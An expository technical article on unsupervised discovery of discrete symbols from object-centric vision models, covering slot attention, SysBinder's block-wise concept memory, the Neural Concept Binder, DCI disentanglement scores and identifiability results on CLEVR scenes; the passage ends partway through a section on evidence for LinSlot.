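# Unsupervised discovery of discrete symbols from object-centric neural representations, and how to inspect and revise them

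## What does it mean for a vision model to discover symbols without labels?

Unsupervised symbol discovery is the machine learning problem of finding a small vocabulary that describes the objects in a collection of images, using only the images. The computer isn't told what a cube is or which objects are blue. In one approach, a neural network first learns to represent each object as a list of numbers. A second procedure sorts these lists into groups and gives each group an identifier, such as A3, which serves as a symbol. Programs can use these symbols much like words, and a person can look up which objects have a given symbol and correct the vocabulary where it is wrong.

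In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) expect that models which extract objects and their properties without labels will generalise better, need fewer examples and cope better with noise. *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer, Wüst and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that carries this process through to editable symbols.

### One scene, three descriptions

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) uses computer-drawn scenes to test visual reasoning. One such scene might show a large gray metal cube and a small blue rubber sphere on a plain background. To a computer, the picture is a grid of pixels. At 128 by 128 pixels, with one value each for red, green and blue, the grid contains 49,152 numbers. Nothing in the grid marks where the cube ends, and shifting the cube a little to the left can change thousands of the numbers.

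A more useful description has one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each object. A vector that a network assigns to one object or image region is called a slot. In the Neural Concept Binder, a slot has 2,048 numbers, divided into equal segments called blocks. With 16 blocks, each has 128 numbers. Each block should encode one attribute, such as shape or colour. Gray and blue are values of the colour attribute. The numbers in a block are continuous, so a slightly darker cube can have a slightly different colour block.

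The shortest description replaces each block with one symbol, so an object has at most 16 symbols in place of 2,048 numbers. The letter in a symbol stands for the block and the number for a group within that block. The model supplies only these identifiers. Stammer and colleagues report how people interpreted some of the symbols in one trained model after looking at examples. People matched B4 with cubes and B1 with spheres, C4 with gray and C7 with blue, and K5 with large objects and K1 with small ones. By these interpretations, the cube in the example would have B4, C4 and K5 among its symbols, and the sphere would have B1, C7 and K1.

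### From pixels to symbols

The encoder is the network that turns the image into vectors. During training, a second network, the decoder, produces an image from those vectors, and both networks are adjusted to reduce the difference between this image and the original. If x is the image, g the encoder and g′ the decoder, the simplest form of training minimises the mean squared difference between x and g′(g(x)). The original image serves as the target, so no one has to label anything.

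The encoder's design divides the vector into objects and attributes, which reconstruction alone would not do. Slots compete for parts of the image through slot attention. *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) introduced SysBinder, a network that also updates each block within a slot separately. They wanted each block to represent at most one attribute, and each attribute to sit entirely in one block. This stage is soft binding, meaning that the network uses graded weights to distribute image information over slots and blocks, so a patch at the edge of the cube may go mostly to one slot and slightly to another.

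A clustering algorithm then puts vectors that lie close together into the same group, again without labels. Singh and colleagues ran a large batch of images through SysBinder, collected the same block from every object and applied k-means, which sorts vectors around k group averages. On simple scenes, one block produced separate groups for spheres and cylinders, another for blue and green objects, and a third grouped objects by position. The Neural Concept Binder adds a step called hard binding, which produces the symbol by using a stored table, the retrieval corpus, to assign each new block to exactly one group.

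Giving symbols to blocks rather than to whole objects keeps the vocabulary small. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024) illustrates this with objects that differ only in colour and shape. With c colours and s shapes, whole-object symbols need c × s codes, while separate symbols for colour and shape need only c + s. In the paper's example, that is 25 codes against 10. CLEVR objects come in 3 shapes, 8 colours, 2 sizes and 2 materials, which makes 96 combinations but only 15 values. Block symbols can also describe new combinations, so a purple cylinder that never appeared in training can still receive the familiar symbols for purple and cylinder.

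### Finding a group, naming it and matching it to a human concept

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. Gandhi and colleagues call an attribute, such as colour, a factor, and call its values, such as red, blue and green, concepts. Stammer and colleagues adopt a definition from psychology, "the label of a set of things that have something in common", and apply the word to the groups that clustering finds. This loose usage makes it easy to claim that a model has discovered the concept gray, which conflates three separate achievements.

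Discovery means that an algorithm has found a group of similar vectors. Naming means that a person or another model has attached a word to the group. Matching means that the group contains the same objects that people would put under that word. Someone who looks at ten examples of C4 and sees ten gray objects might name the symbol "gray". But the examples would be just as convincing if C4 contained only the large gray objects and the small ones were under another symbol. Establishing a match requires knowing the true attributes of many objects, including objects outside the group.

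Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, measured discovery and naming separately. They started from CLIP, a pretrained model that places images and texts in a common vector space, and trained another network to break its image vectors into a large set of features, few of them active for any one image. They then named each feature with the closest of 20,000 common English words. In a user study, people saw the images that activated a feature most strongly and judged whether these shared a recognisable idea and, if so, whether the name was accurate. Raters tended to find features less coherent when they lay far from their nearest word, which suggests that some features have no meaning that people would recognise. The study did not test matching in the strict sense, because the raters saw only the strongest examples and not the images that a feature had missed.

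### Discrete and continuous codes

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for wanting symbols in an AI system. The first is that the system might need them for its own reasoning, though they leave open whether it does. The second is that people need symbols to interact with the system, which they argue is true whatever the system uses internally.

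Programs are the clearest example of something that needs symbols as input. Johnson and colleagues paired each CLEVR question with a small program that runs on a list of objects and their attributes. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The same kind of program works on discovered symbols once somebody knows which symbol goes with which colour. In the example scene, counting the objects that carry C4, the symbol for gray, gives one. Rule learners need symbols too. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) converts the output of a vision network into logical statements about the colour, shape and size of each object, from which a separate program induces rules such as "contains a yellow sphere". A person can also list a finite vocabulary of symbols, look at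 examples of each entry, and replace two symbols for purple with one, which the 2,048 numbers of a slot don't allow.

Continuous codes are easier to train than discrete ones. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error. A small change in the weights changes a continuous code slightly, but it usually leaves a discrete choice the same and occasionally makes it jump, which gives little information about which direction reduces the error. Continuous codes also keep more detail. The objects in CLEVR can stand anywhere on the floor, and a vector can record the exact spot, while a symbol can at best mark a region.

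The extra detail can cause problems. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 models that reason through concepts, describes one called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. For instance, a score for "gray" might encode size in its later decimals. Continuous scores are more prone to leakage than discrete ones. The survey finds no representation that is best for every purpose, and some recent systems, including the Neural Concept Binder, keep both kinds by learning with continuous vectors and deriving symbols from them afterwards.

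### The contrast with concept bottleneck models

Most work on readable intermediate concepts uses another family of models, the concept bottleneck models that Knab and colleagues survey. In these models, an encoder and a concept layer first score the input on a set of concepts, and a predictor, often a simple weighted sum, then computes the answer from those scores alone. In the survey's example, a model classifies a photograph of a living room as a bedroom because its score for "bed" is 0.8. When a user sees that there is no bed and sets the score to zero, the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining.

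The concepts in bottleneck models usually come from outside the model. In early versions, experts chose the vocabulary and annotated the training images with it. Many later versions take the vocabulary from a large language model and detect the concepts with a pretrained model such as CLIP. This removes the annotation work but makes the result depend on which concepts the pretrained model can recognize. A survey by Knab and colleagues describes both approaches as top-down, because the concepts are defined before the model learns to detect them. Label-free discovery is bottom-up, in that the model finds patterns and someone then has to work out what they mean. The two families overlap, and the survey counts the Neural Concept Binder among the bottleneck models.

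Training with a few labels falls between the extremes. Tiwari and colleagues reserve named parts of each slot for shape, colour, size and material, and use labels on a fraction of the images to tie each part to its attribute. With labels on 700 of the 70,000 CLEVR images, their model identified shapes correctly 71 per cent of the time but colours only 22 per cent, not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours. With every image labelled, the figures rose to 93 and 91 per cent. The errors carried over to the rule learner, which found the yellow-sphere rule even with 700 labelled images but needed labels on about a quarter of the images to find a rule about a large blue sphere together with a small yellow one. A few labels therefore establish which attribute each part of a slot represents, but do not by themselves make its values reliable.

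Without labels, even the purpose of each block in the code is left open. The reconstruction error measures only how closely the decoder's drawing resembles the original. An encoder could use one block for colour and another for size, or combine both in a single block with values such as "large and gray", "small and gray" and "large and blue". If the decoder can redraw the scene equally well from either code, the error is the same. Tiwari and colleagues point out that the concepts people care about often occur together, as apple and red do, so we can't rely on independent variation to separate them. They also cite a proof by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised learning cannot guarantee the separation without further assumptions.

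For the trained model behind the example, Stammer and colleagues also list symbols that are less tidy than B4 and C4. H5 covered both red and gray objects, O1 covered objects that were small or blue, and P2 covered objects that were blue, green or purple. Gray appeared in four different blocks. A program that treated H5 as a synonym for "gray" would count red objects too, and only inspection would reveal why.

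### The CLEVR scenes

To check symbols against human categories, researchers need images whose attributes they know exactly, which is the main reason the field uses computer-generated scenes so much. Johnson and colleagues made each of the 100,000 CLEVR images by rendering a random list of three to ten objects, so the true shape, colour, size, material and position of every object are on record. An encoder trained without labels never receives this record, which researchers use only for evaluation. Because the generator picks the attributes at random, colour gives no hint of shape. The difficulty of telling "apple" from "red" therefore hardly arises, and CLEVR is an easy test in this respect.

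Singh and colleagues made three variants with larger objects, to bring out shape and texture.

| Dataset | What differs between objects | Colours or materials |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | shape (3), colour, size (2), material (2), position | 8 colours; shiny metal or matte rubber |
| CLEVR-Easy | shape, colour, position; all objects are large and metallic | 8 colours |
| CLEVR-Hard | shape, colour, size, material, position | 137 colours |
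| CLEVR-Tex | shape, material, position | 57 textured materials, on objects and backgrounds |

Colour is harder to divide into discrete symbols in CLEVR-Hard. Eight colours form well-separated groups, but many of the dataset's 137 colours are close to one another, so it is no longer obvious how many colour symbols there should be.

CLEVR-Tex is Singh and colleagues' variant of a benchmark introduced in *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021). The original benchmark covers objects and backgrounds with 60 materials, including rock, brickwork and fabric, and adds a monkey's head to the usual shapes. Methods that separated the plain CLEVR objects very well all fell short on these scenes. Karazija and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to each object's uniform colour, which makes it easy to tell from its surroundings. On CLEVR-Tex, Singh and colleagues still found a block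 whose clusters grouped spheres together despite very different surface patterns, though they describe SysBinder's overall performance as still far from perfect.

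## How does a network split an image into objects and their attributes?

SysBinder, the network that produces the Neural Concept Binder's continuous codes, alternates between two operations. Spatial binding divides the image among the slots, and factor binding sorts the information in each slot into blocks. Spatial binding uses slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020).

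### How slots divide up the image

A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, first turns the pixels into a grid of feature vectors. Each feature describes one location and its surroundings, and the network adds information about where that location is. For a CLEVR image of 128 by 128 pixels, SysBinder's grid is 64 by 64, which makes 4,096 features. The slots start as random vectors, all drawn from one bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread the network learns. Slot attention then repeats the following steps, three times in the standard setup:

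1. Learned linear maps compute a query from each slot, and a key and a value from each feature. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length, gives a score for how well that slot fits that feature.
2. For each feature, a softmax turns the scores of all the slots into shares. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the shares of one feature add up to one.
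3. Each slot takes the average of the feature values, weighted by its shares.
4. A small recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), combines this average with the old slot to give the new slot. A further small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), can then adjust the result.

An example with two slots and three features shows how this separates objects. The feature (4, 0) comes from the gray cube, (0, 4) from the blue sphere, and (3, 1) from the edge of the cube, where a little of the sphere is visible. The slots start at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the features serve as their own keys and values, the slots serve as their own queries, and each weighted average replaces the old slot.

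The edge feature has a dot product of 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 with slot 1 and 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 with slot 2. Dividing by √2 gives 2.47 and 1.77, which the softmax turns into shares of 0.67 and 0.33. Likewise, slot 1 gets 0.80 of the cube feature and 0.20 of the sphere feature. Dividing slot 1's three shares by their total, 1.67, gives the weights for its average, which are 48 per cent for the cube, 40 for the edge and 12 for the sphere. Slot 1 moves to this average, (3.13, 0.87), which is much closer to the cube than where it started. Slot 2 moves to (1.33, 2.67), towards the sphere. Because the slots now differ more, the next round divides the features more sharply.

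| Feature | Slot 1's share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (4, 0) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Edge of cube (3, 1) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Sphere (0, 4) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Slots compete in the sense that any share of a feature given to one slot is unavailable to the others. Ordinary attention applies the softmax across the features, separately for each slot, so both slots could concentrate on the cube and leave out the sphere. When Locatello and colleagues tried this version, performance fell significantly. They also found that replacing the weighted average with a weighted sum made training less stable.

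The slots need different random starting values because they all use the same learned maps and the same GRU. Two slots that began with identical numbers would receive identical shares and never separate. Since no slot has a fixed role, a user can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on CLEVR scenes of at most six objects, then gave it eleven slots and scenes of up to ten objects, and it still separated the objects well.

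The simplified arithmetic above is close to soft k-means, a clustering method in which each point belongs to every group to some degree. Locatello and colleagues tested a version like this, without the learned maps and the GRU, and scored it with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). ARI compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true one, and is about 0 for a random grouping and 100 per cent for a perfect match. On the scenes of at most six objects, the simplified version reached 75.5 per cent and full slot attention reached 98.8 per cent. IODINE, an earlier model that repeatedly decodes the image and corrects its slots, also reached 98.8 per cent, but took about seven days to train, compared with one day for slot attention on the same hardware.

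None of these steps defines an object. Locatello and colleagues point out that slot attention would divide an image by colour or region just as readily if that helped with the training task. In one run on images of Tetris-like shapes, their model cut the picture into stripes. A model trained on greyscale CLEVR scenes still reached 98.5 per cent, so colour isn't essential.

### How SysBinder divides a slot into blocks

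An ordinary slot collects the information about one object without organizing it by attribute. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) makes the related criticism that slot models group connected regions well but arguably often fail to tie complex attributes such as texture to the right object.

SysBinder keeps the first three steps of slot attention and changes the update. It cuts each slot's weighted average into M equal segments, one for each block. Each block receives only its own segment and has its own GRU and MLP. Singh and colleagues used 8 blocks of 256 numbers for CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex and 16 blocks of 128 numbers for CLEVR-Hard, so every slot has 2,048 numbers.

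Each updated block then passes through its concept memory, a set of 64 learned vectors that belongs to that block position and is the same for all slots. If s is the block, d its length and C the matrix whose rows are the memory vectors, SysBinder replaces s with

softmax(s·Cᵀ / √d)·C.

The product s·Cᵀ gives one score for each memory vector, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the final multiplication mixes the memory vectors in those proportions. This mixture entirely replaces the old block. The new blocks together form the slot, which again competes as a whole for image features in the next round.

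With two memory vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 2), a block of (1.5, 0.5) has scores of 3/√2 and 1/√2, which give weights of 0.80 and 0.20 and a rebuilt block of (1.61, 0.39). A block of (3.5, 2.5) gives the same weights and rebuilt block, because the weights depend only on the difference between the block's two numbers. The memory therefore removes any information the network encoded in the overall size of the numbers. In the real network, the rebuilt block is a weighted average of the 64 memory vectors, so it can vary in at most 63 independent directions, although it consists of 128 or 256 numbers.

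This restriction makes it harder to store several attributes in one block. In CLEVR, a block that holds both colour and shape has to distinguish 24 combinations with a single memory, while separate blocks can each use a whole memory for one attribute. Reconstruction is therefore easier when different blocks hold different attributes, which encourages the network to separate them during training but doesn't guarantee that it will. Gandhi and colleagues interpret the memory statistically, as an assumption that the values of each attribute fall into a fixed number of bell-shaped groups.

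The rebuilt block is still continuous, so it doesn't jump from one memory vector to another. Raising the first number of the block above from 1.5 to 1.6 moves the result slightly, from (1.61, 0.39) to (1.65, 0.35). Singh and colleagues examined the weights in a trained model and found that each block mixed several memory vectors, although training could have put nearly all the weight on one. Over a batch of 300 images, the model used most of the memory vectors. *Neural Concept Binder* calls the memory a codebook, but a network with a codebook usually picks one entry, while SysBinder blends many.

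### How the decoder redraws the image

During training, a decoder has to reproduce the image from the blocks. Slot attention originally used a mixture decoder, which draws a separate picture from each slot, with a mask marking where it should show, and adds the masked pictures together. In *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*, Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021) pointed out that the part that draws from each slot has to be weak, which blurs the details. A powerful one could draw the whole scene from a single slot, so the network would have no reason to separate the objects. The decoder also draws each picture independently, so combining slots from different images produces a scene that looks pasted together.

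Their alternative, SLATE, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a decoder that produces the image piece by piece. SysBinder uses the same decoder. A separate network called a discrete variational autoencoder (dVAE) divides the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and compresses each patch into one of 4,096 possible tokens, so an image of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The transformer predicts each token from the blocks and the preceding tokens, and the dVAE converts the tokens back into pixels. These tokens are unrelated to the symbols that the Neural Concept Binder later derives from blocks.

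A transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set, so the order of the blocks cannot indicate which one holds colour or which ones belong to the same object. SysBinder supplies this information through a block coupler, which adds to each block a learned vector marking its position within the slot. These position vectors are the same for every object. A one-layer transformer then passes information between the blocks of each slot, so that each block carries some information showing that they came from the same slot. SysBinder does not number the slots, although that would be simpler, because their order is arbitrary and the decoder might fail when given more slots than in training.

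The loss is the cross-entropy of the tokens. For each patch, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the transformer gave to the correct token, and the total is the sum over all patches:

L = −Σ log p(correct token | earlier tokens, blocks).

A probability of 0.9 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The dVAE has its own loss, the squared difference between the original and the redrawn patches. Singh and colleagues trained the two parts together.

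*Neural Concept Binder* instead gives the simpler loss described earlier, the mean squared error between the two images. This is probably a simplification, since according to an appendix, its SysBinder was trained in the original setup with the published settings. In that setup, the squared error on pixels trains only the dVAE, and the slots and blocks learn from predicting tokens.

The two objectives can favour different models. On CLEVR, SLATE's reconstructions had a larger squared error than those of slot attention with a mixture decoder (49.95 against 29.59), but were more realistic by the Fréchet inception distance (37.42 against 55.95). This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match.

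### How to measure whether blocks match attributes

Singh and colleagues measured whether each block holds one attribute, which good reconstructions don't guarantee. They used the DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The scores require the true attributes, so they first matched the slots to the true objects by comparing their outlines. For each attribute, they then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute's value from the slot. The probes are sets of decision trees, which also give a number for how much each part of the slot contributed to the prediction. Adding these numbers within each block gives a table with one row per attribute and one column per block.

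Disentanglement (D) asks whether a block serves only one attribute. Take one block's column and divide it by its total, so that the importances p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one. With K attributes, the block's score is

D = 1 − H, where H = −Σ p log p, with logarithms to base K.

The entropy H measures how evenly a block's importance is spread across the attributes. In CLEVR-Easy, which has three attributes, a block used only for colour scores 1 and a block used equally for colour, shape and position scores 0. A block with importances of 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for shape scores 0.70. The overall score averages the block scores, weighted by each block's importance, so unused blocks hardly affect it.

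Completeness (C) applies the same formula to a row of the table, with the number of blocks as the base of the logarithm. It measures how far an attribute is concentrated in a single block. If colour is spread equally over two of eight blocks, its completeness is 0.67, and over four of eight it is 0.33. A code can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if two blocks encode only colour, each has perfect disentanglement, but colour has poor completeness.

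Informativeness (I) is how well the probes predict the attributes. Eastwood and Williams report it as an error, so lower is better, while Singh and colleagues report the average accuracy, so higher is better.

All three scores depend on the probe. Eastwood and Williams tested several models on pictures of a teapot that varied in pose and colour. With linear probes, the error was 0.37 for a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that encodes each image as a probability distribution, and 0.23 for InfoGAN. With decision trees, the errors fell to 0.09 and 0.13, so the VAE now had the lower error. The VAE's disentanglement score also rose from 0.67 to 0.86, although its code was the same. For this reason, *DCI-ES* (2022) adds a separate score for explicitness, which accounts for the probe's capacity.

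*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the entropy formula because it can give a low score to a code that reflects one attribute well and all the others equally poorly, when such a code should score highly. For example, a block with importances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.42, while one with 0.8, 0.2 and 0 scores 0.54, although the main attribute is equally dominant in both. DCI scores are therefore most useful for comparing models evaluated with the same probes, and a value such as 0.7 means little on its own.

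### How SysBinder compares with earlier models

Singh and colleagues compared SysBinder with IODINE, slot attention and SLATE on CLEVR-Easy, CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex. IODINE was the main baseline for finding attributes because it builds on the VAE, whose training objective encourages the individual numbers in a code to vary independently. Slot attention and SLATE have no mechanism for separating attributes within a slot.

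SysBinder nearly doubled the disentanglement and completeness scores of the other models on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard. It also predicted the attributes more accurately and separated the objects better, measured by ARI on foreground pixels. On the textured scenes of CLEVR-Tex, IODINE and slot attention failed completely, and SLATE was the only earlier model that worked.

The completeness comparison somewhat favours SysBinder. Each attribute should be held in one unit, which is a whole block of 128 or 256 numbers in SysBinder but a single number in the other models, since their slots have no blocks. A slot attention model that used 20 numbers only for colour would lose completeness for spreading colour over 20 units, while SysBinder can use 256 numbers within one block without penalty. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by training versions of IODINE with as few numbers per slot as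 SysBinder has blocks, and others with up to 256. They also increased the pressure towards independence in IODINE's training, but none of these changes brought it close to SysBinder.

A high DCI score shows that a probe can read an attribute from a block, but not that the decoder uses the block for that attribute alone. Singh and colleagues tested this by swapping blocks between objects. They used their k-means groups to identify the blocks that held colour, shape and so on. They then exchanged, for example, the colour blocks of two objects in a scene and had the decoder draw the result. In the images they show, the two objects exchange colours and keep their shapes and positions. The swaps also worked for textured objects in CLEVR-Tex. They could also produce objects with new combinations of attributes by combining blocks from several images.

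Swapping blocks gives better evidence of separate attributes than the DCI scores do, because it shows the effect of changing one block. But the paper presents examples without a success rate, and when Gandhi and colleagues repeated the test on CLEVR-Hard, even their best SysBinder model had trouble swapping size.

### Which parts of the design matter

To find out what produces the separation, Singh and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and retrained the model on CLEVR-Easy.

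| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the concept memory | Disentanglement and completeness fall significantly; segmentation and informativeness do not change |
| Remove the recurrent update | Segmentation and all DCI scores fall significantly |
| Use the same update network for all blocks | No significant difference |
| Also share one concept memory among all blocks | Completeness falls, but not drastically |
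| Remove the block coupler | Performance falls severely, and some training runs fail completely |
| Join the blocks of each slot into one vector for the transformer | Segmentation becomes significantly worse, DCI slightly worse |
| Replace the transformer with a mixture decoder | Disentanglement and completeness fall a lot |

When the concept memory is removed, the probes predict the attributes just as well, so the slots still hold the same information about each object, but it is no longer sorted by block. This supports the argument that the memory pushes blocks to specialise. Sharing one memory among all the blocks reduces the separation much less than removing the memory does. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing each block through the update and the memory independently matters more for the separation than giving the blocks separate weights.

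The decoder also affects how cleanly the blocks separate, even though it isn't used to compute them after training. The version with a mixture decoder instead of a transformer also receives each slot as one long vector rather than as separate blocks. Joining the blocks but keeping the transformer lowered the DCI scores only slightly, so most of the drop probably comes from the mixture decoder itself. Anyone who rebuilt SysBinder from the squared-error formula in *Neural Concept Binder*, with a mixture decoder to match, would therefore probably get much less cleanly separated blocks.

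Adding memory vectors improved the scores, especially completeness, and larger blocks gave steady gains. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more expressive block can hold a whole attribute, while a smaller one would have to share it with other blocks. A block therefore needs enough room for one attribute and some limit on what else it can hold.

The number of blocks has a similar lower limit. Models with four blocks had low disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy, even though the dataset has only three attributes. Models with eight blocks did better, and using 16 brought little further gain. A user who doesn't know how many attributes the images have can therefore safely choose a generous number of blocks, but some attributes will end up in several of them, as gray did in four blocks of the Neural Concept Binder's trained model.

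## Why should the blocks match attributes that people would name?

SysBinder is trained only to reconstruct images accurately, yet its blocks often correspond to colour, shape and position. A factor is anything that varies in the process behind the images, and in CLEVR the factors are the attributes that the scene generator picks at random. The images alone do not guarantee that the blocks will match these factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that for any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many other sets mix those factors and still produce the same distribution of images.

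### How mixed factors can produce the same images

Suppose that objects differ only in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. The two vary independently, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new factors also each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is zero. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent, and the pair (w₁, w₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂).

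Suppose a decoder draws objects from their size and brightness. A second decoder could rotate w₁ and w₂ back to size and brightness, then draw the same objects. Both decoders reproduce every image equally well, but each of the second one's inputs mixes the two attributes. An object with size 1 and brightness 1 has the code w = (1.41, 0). If its brightness alone falls to −1, the code becomes (0, −1.41), so both numbers change. A person who inspected w₁ would find large bright objects at one end and small dark ones at the other.

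Other angles work too, so there are infinitely many alternatives. The factors don't have to be Gaussian either, because one can stretch any independent continuous factors into Gaussians, rotate them and undo the stretching. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited images would not help us choose between the competing explanations, because they all predict the same images.

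The theorem applies only to continuous factors, but discrete attributes can mix in a similar way. If all four combinations of size and material are equally common in CLEVR, one block could record an object's size while another recorded whether it was in the group "large metal or small rubber" or the group "large rubber or small metal". Size and group are also independent, each has two equally common values, and together they determine the material.

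Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods need assumptions about both the model and the data. The model has to favour one explanation over the others, and that explanation has to be correct for the data. The commentary adds that the theorem does not account for any structure that real images may have, so a model might still learn the right factors in practice.

To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variants of the VAE, without slots, on seven datasets of fairly simple images. They compared six methods designed to separate factors. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the random numbers used in training. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did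 not reliably identify the good runs. When settings that had worked well on one dataset were used on another, picked at random, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59 per cent of the time. Someone without labels might therefore train a good model and be unable to tell it from a bad one.

### What LinSlot assumes

A statistical model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters fits the distribution of the data. Researchers usually accept a weaker version that allows harmless changes, such as a different order of the blocks. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi and colleagues propose a set of assumptions that they argue makes the blocks identifiable in this sense. They assume that every image arises in three steps:

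1. For each attribute of an object, the process picks a value, such as red, and draws a block vector from a Gaussian centred on that value. Over many objects, each block follows a mixture of Gaussians, with one Gaussian per value.
2. Each block makes its own contribution to the object's slot, and the slot is the sum of these contributions plus a constant and some noise: s = f₁(c₁) + … + f_M(c_M) + b + noise, where c₁ to c_M are the blocks.
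3. A decoder draws the image from all the slots.

The mixture helps because its clumps show the direction of the axes, while a single round Gaussian looks the same from every angle. Suppose two attributes each have two values, with clumps near −1 and 1. Together they form four clumps at the corners of a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the corners lie at (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The first coordinate now has three clumps, and it is no longer independent of the second, because whenever the first is near 1.41, the second must be near 0. The rotated factors therefore break assumptions that the original ones satisfy.

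Because the slot is a sum, a given change to one attribute always adds the same vector to it, which Gandhi and colleagues call a delta direction. For example, turning a red object blue adds the same vector whether the object is a cube or a sphere.

Their informal theorem states that the blocks are identifiable up to their order and a constant shift, under these conditions:

- The slots are fixed and given.
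- Each function f is piecewise affine, which means that it consists of linear pieces, like the functions that many common neural networks compute.
- The blocks together have no more numbers than the slot.
- No attribute's number of values equals the product of the numbers for two other attributes.

The theorem assumes the slots are given, so it doesn't show that a network will find the right objects. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (2024) addresses that earlier step. Gandhi and colleagues leave a proof covering both steps to future work.

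Most of the proof relies on *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022), which shows that a Gaussian mixture and a piecewise affine decoder determine the underlying factors up to an affine map, meaning any combination of stretching, rotating and shifting. This still allows mixing like that in the 45-degree example. To exclude it, the paper also requires that the numbers vary independently within each Gaussian, and that for some pair of Gaussians, the variance of each number changes by a different ratio from one Gaussian to the other. For instance, the variance of one number might double while that of another triples.

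Gandhi and colleagues use the stronger result but don't list this condition in their theorem. When they justify LinSlot's concept memory, they even assume that all the Gaussians have the same spread, which makes every ratio equal to 1. The proof as written therefore has a gap, though its conclusion might still hold because older results show that one can recover independent non-Gaussian sources from a linear mixture.

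### Do CLEVR scenes meet the conditions?

The condition on the number of values prevents a block from holding two attributes at once. Two attributes with two values each produce four combinations, which a block with three Gaussians cannot represent. CLEVR has 3 shapes, 8 colours, 2 sizes and 2 materials. Multiplying any two of these numbers gives 4, 6, 16 or 24, none of which is 2, 3 or 8, so CLEVR meets the condition.

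A version with 4 colours would fail the condition, because 4 = 2 × 2. Suppose the colours were light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. The block meant for colour could then hold the four combinations of size and material, while one of the other blocks held light or dark and the other held red or blue. All three blocks would still have the expected number of clumps. The proof therefore no longer rules out a network that mixes the attributes, though a network may still keep them separate.

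Someone who doesn't know the attributes can't check these numbers, and LinSlot doesn't match them, but gives every block 64 memory vectors. The condition then holds formally, since 64 does not equal 64 × 64. But 64 vectors are more than enough for one block to encode all 24 combinations of colour and shape, so the count no longer keeps colour and shape in separate blocks.

Position is harder to fit into the theorem because it is continuous, as is size in CLEVR-Hard. Kivva and colleagues note that a mixture with enough Gaussians can approximate any distribution, so the assumption can still hold approximately. But the number of Gaussians depends on how close the approximation should be. CLEVR would fail the condition with 24 Gaussians for position, because 24 = 3 × 8, but would pass with 25, although the scenes are the same. A model could also reasonably store the two coordinates of position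 in either one block or two.

LinSlot also assumes that the objects in an image are independent of one another. Johnson and colleagues prevented CLEVR objects from intersecting, so the position of one object restricts where the others can be. This probably violates the independence assumption only slightly.

The implementation also breaks the condition on size. Each slot has 192 numbers, but each of its 8 or 16 blocks also has 192, so the blocks together have at least 1,536. Much smaller blocks might be enough. Gandhi and colleagues estimated how many dimensions of a CLEVR-Hard slot each attribute effectively uses, and found about 8 for position, 7 for colour, 5 for shape and 3 each for material and size, which add up to 27 before rounding.

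### Evidence for LinSlot

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether slots are sums in existing slot models, which were not trained to have this property. They made sets of four images. The first two differ in one attribute of one object, such as whether it is red or blue. The last two show the same change in an object that differs from the first in some other attribute. Subtracting the slots within each pair gives two estimates of the same delta direction.

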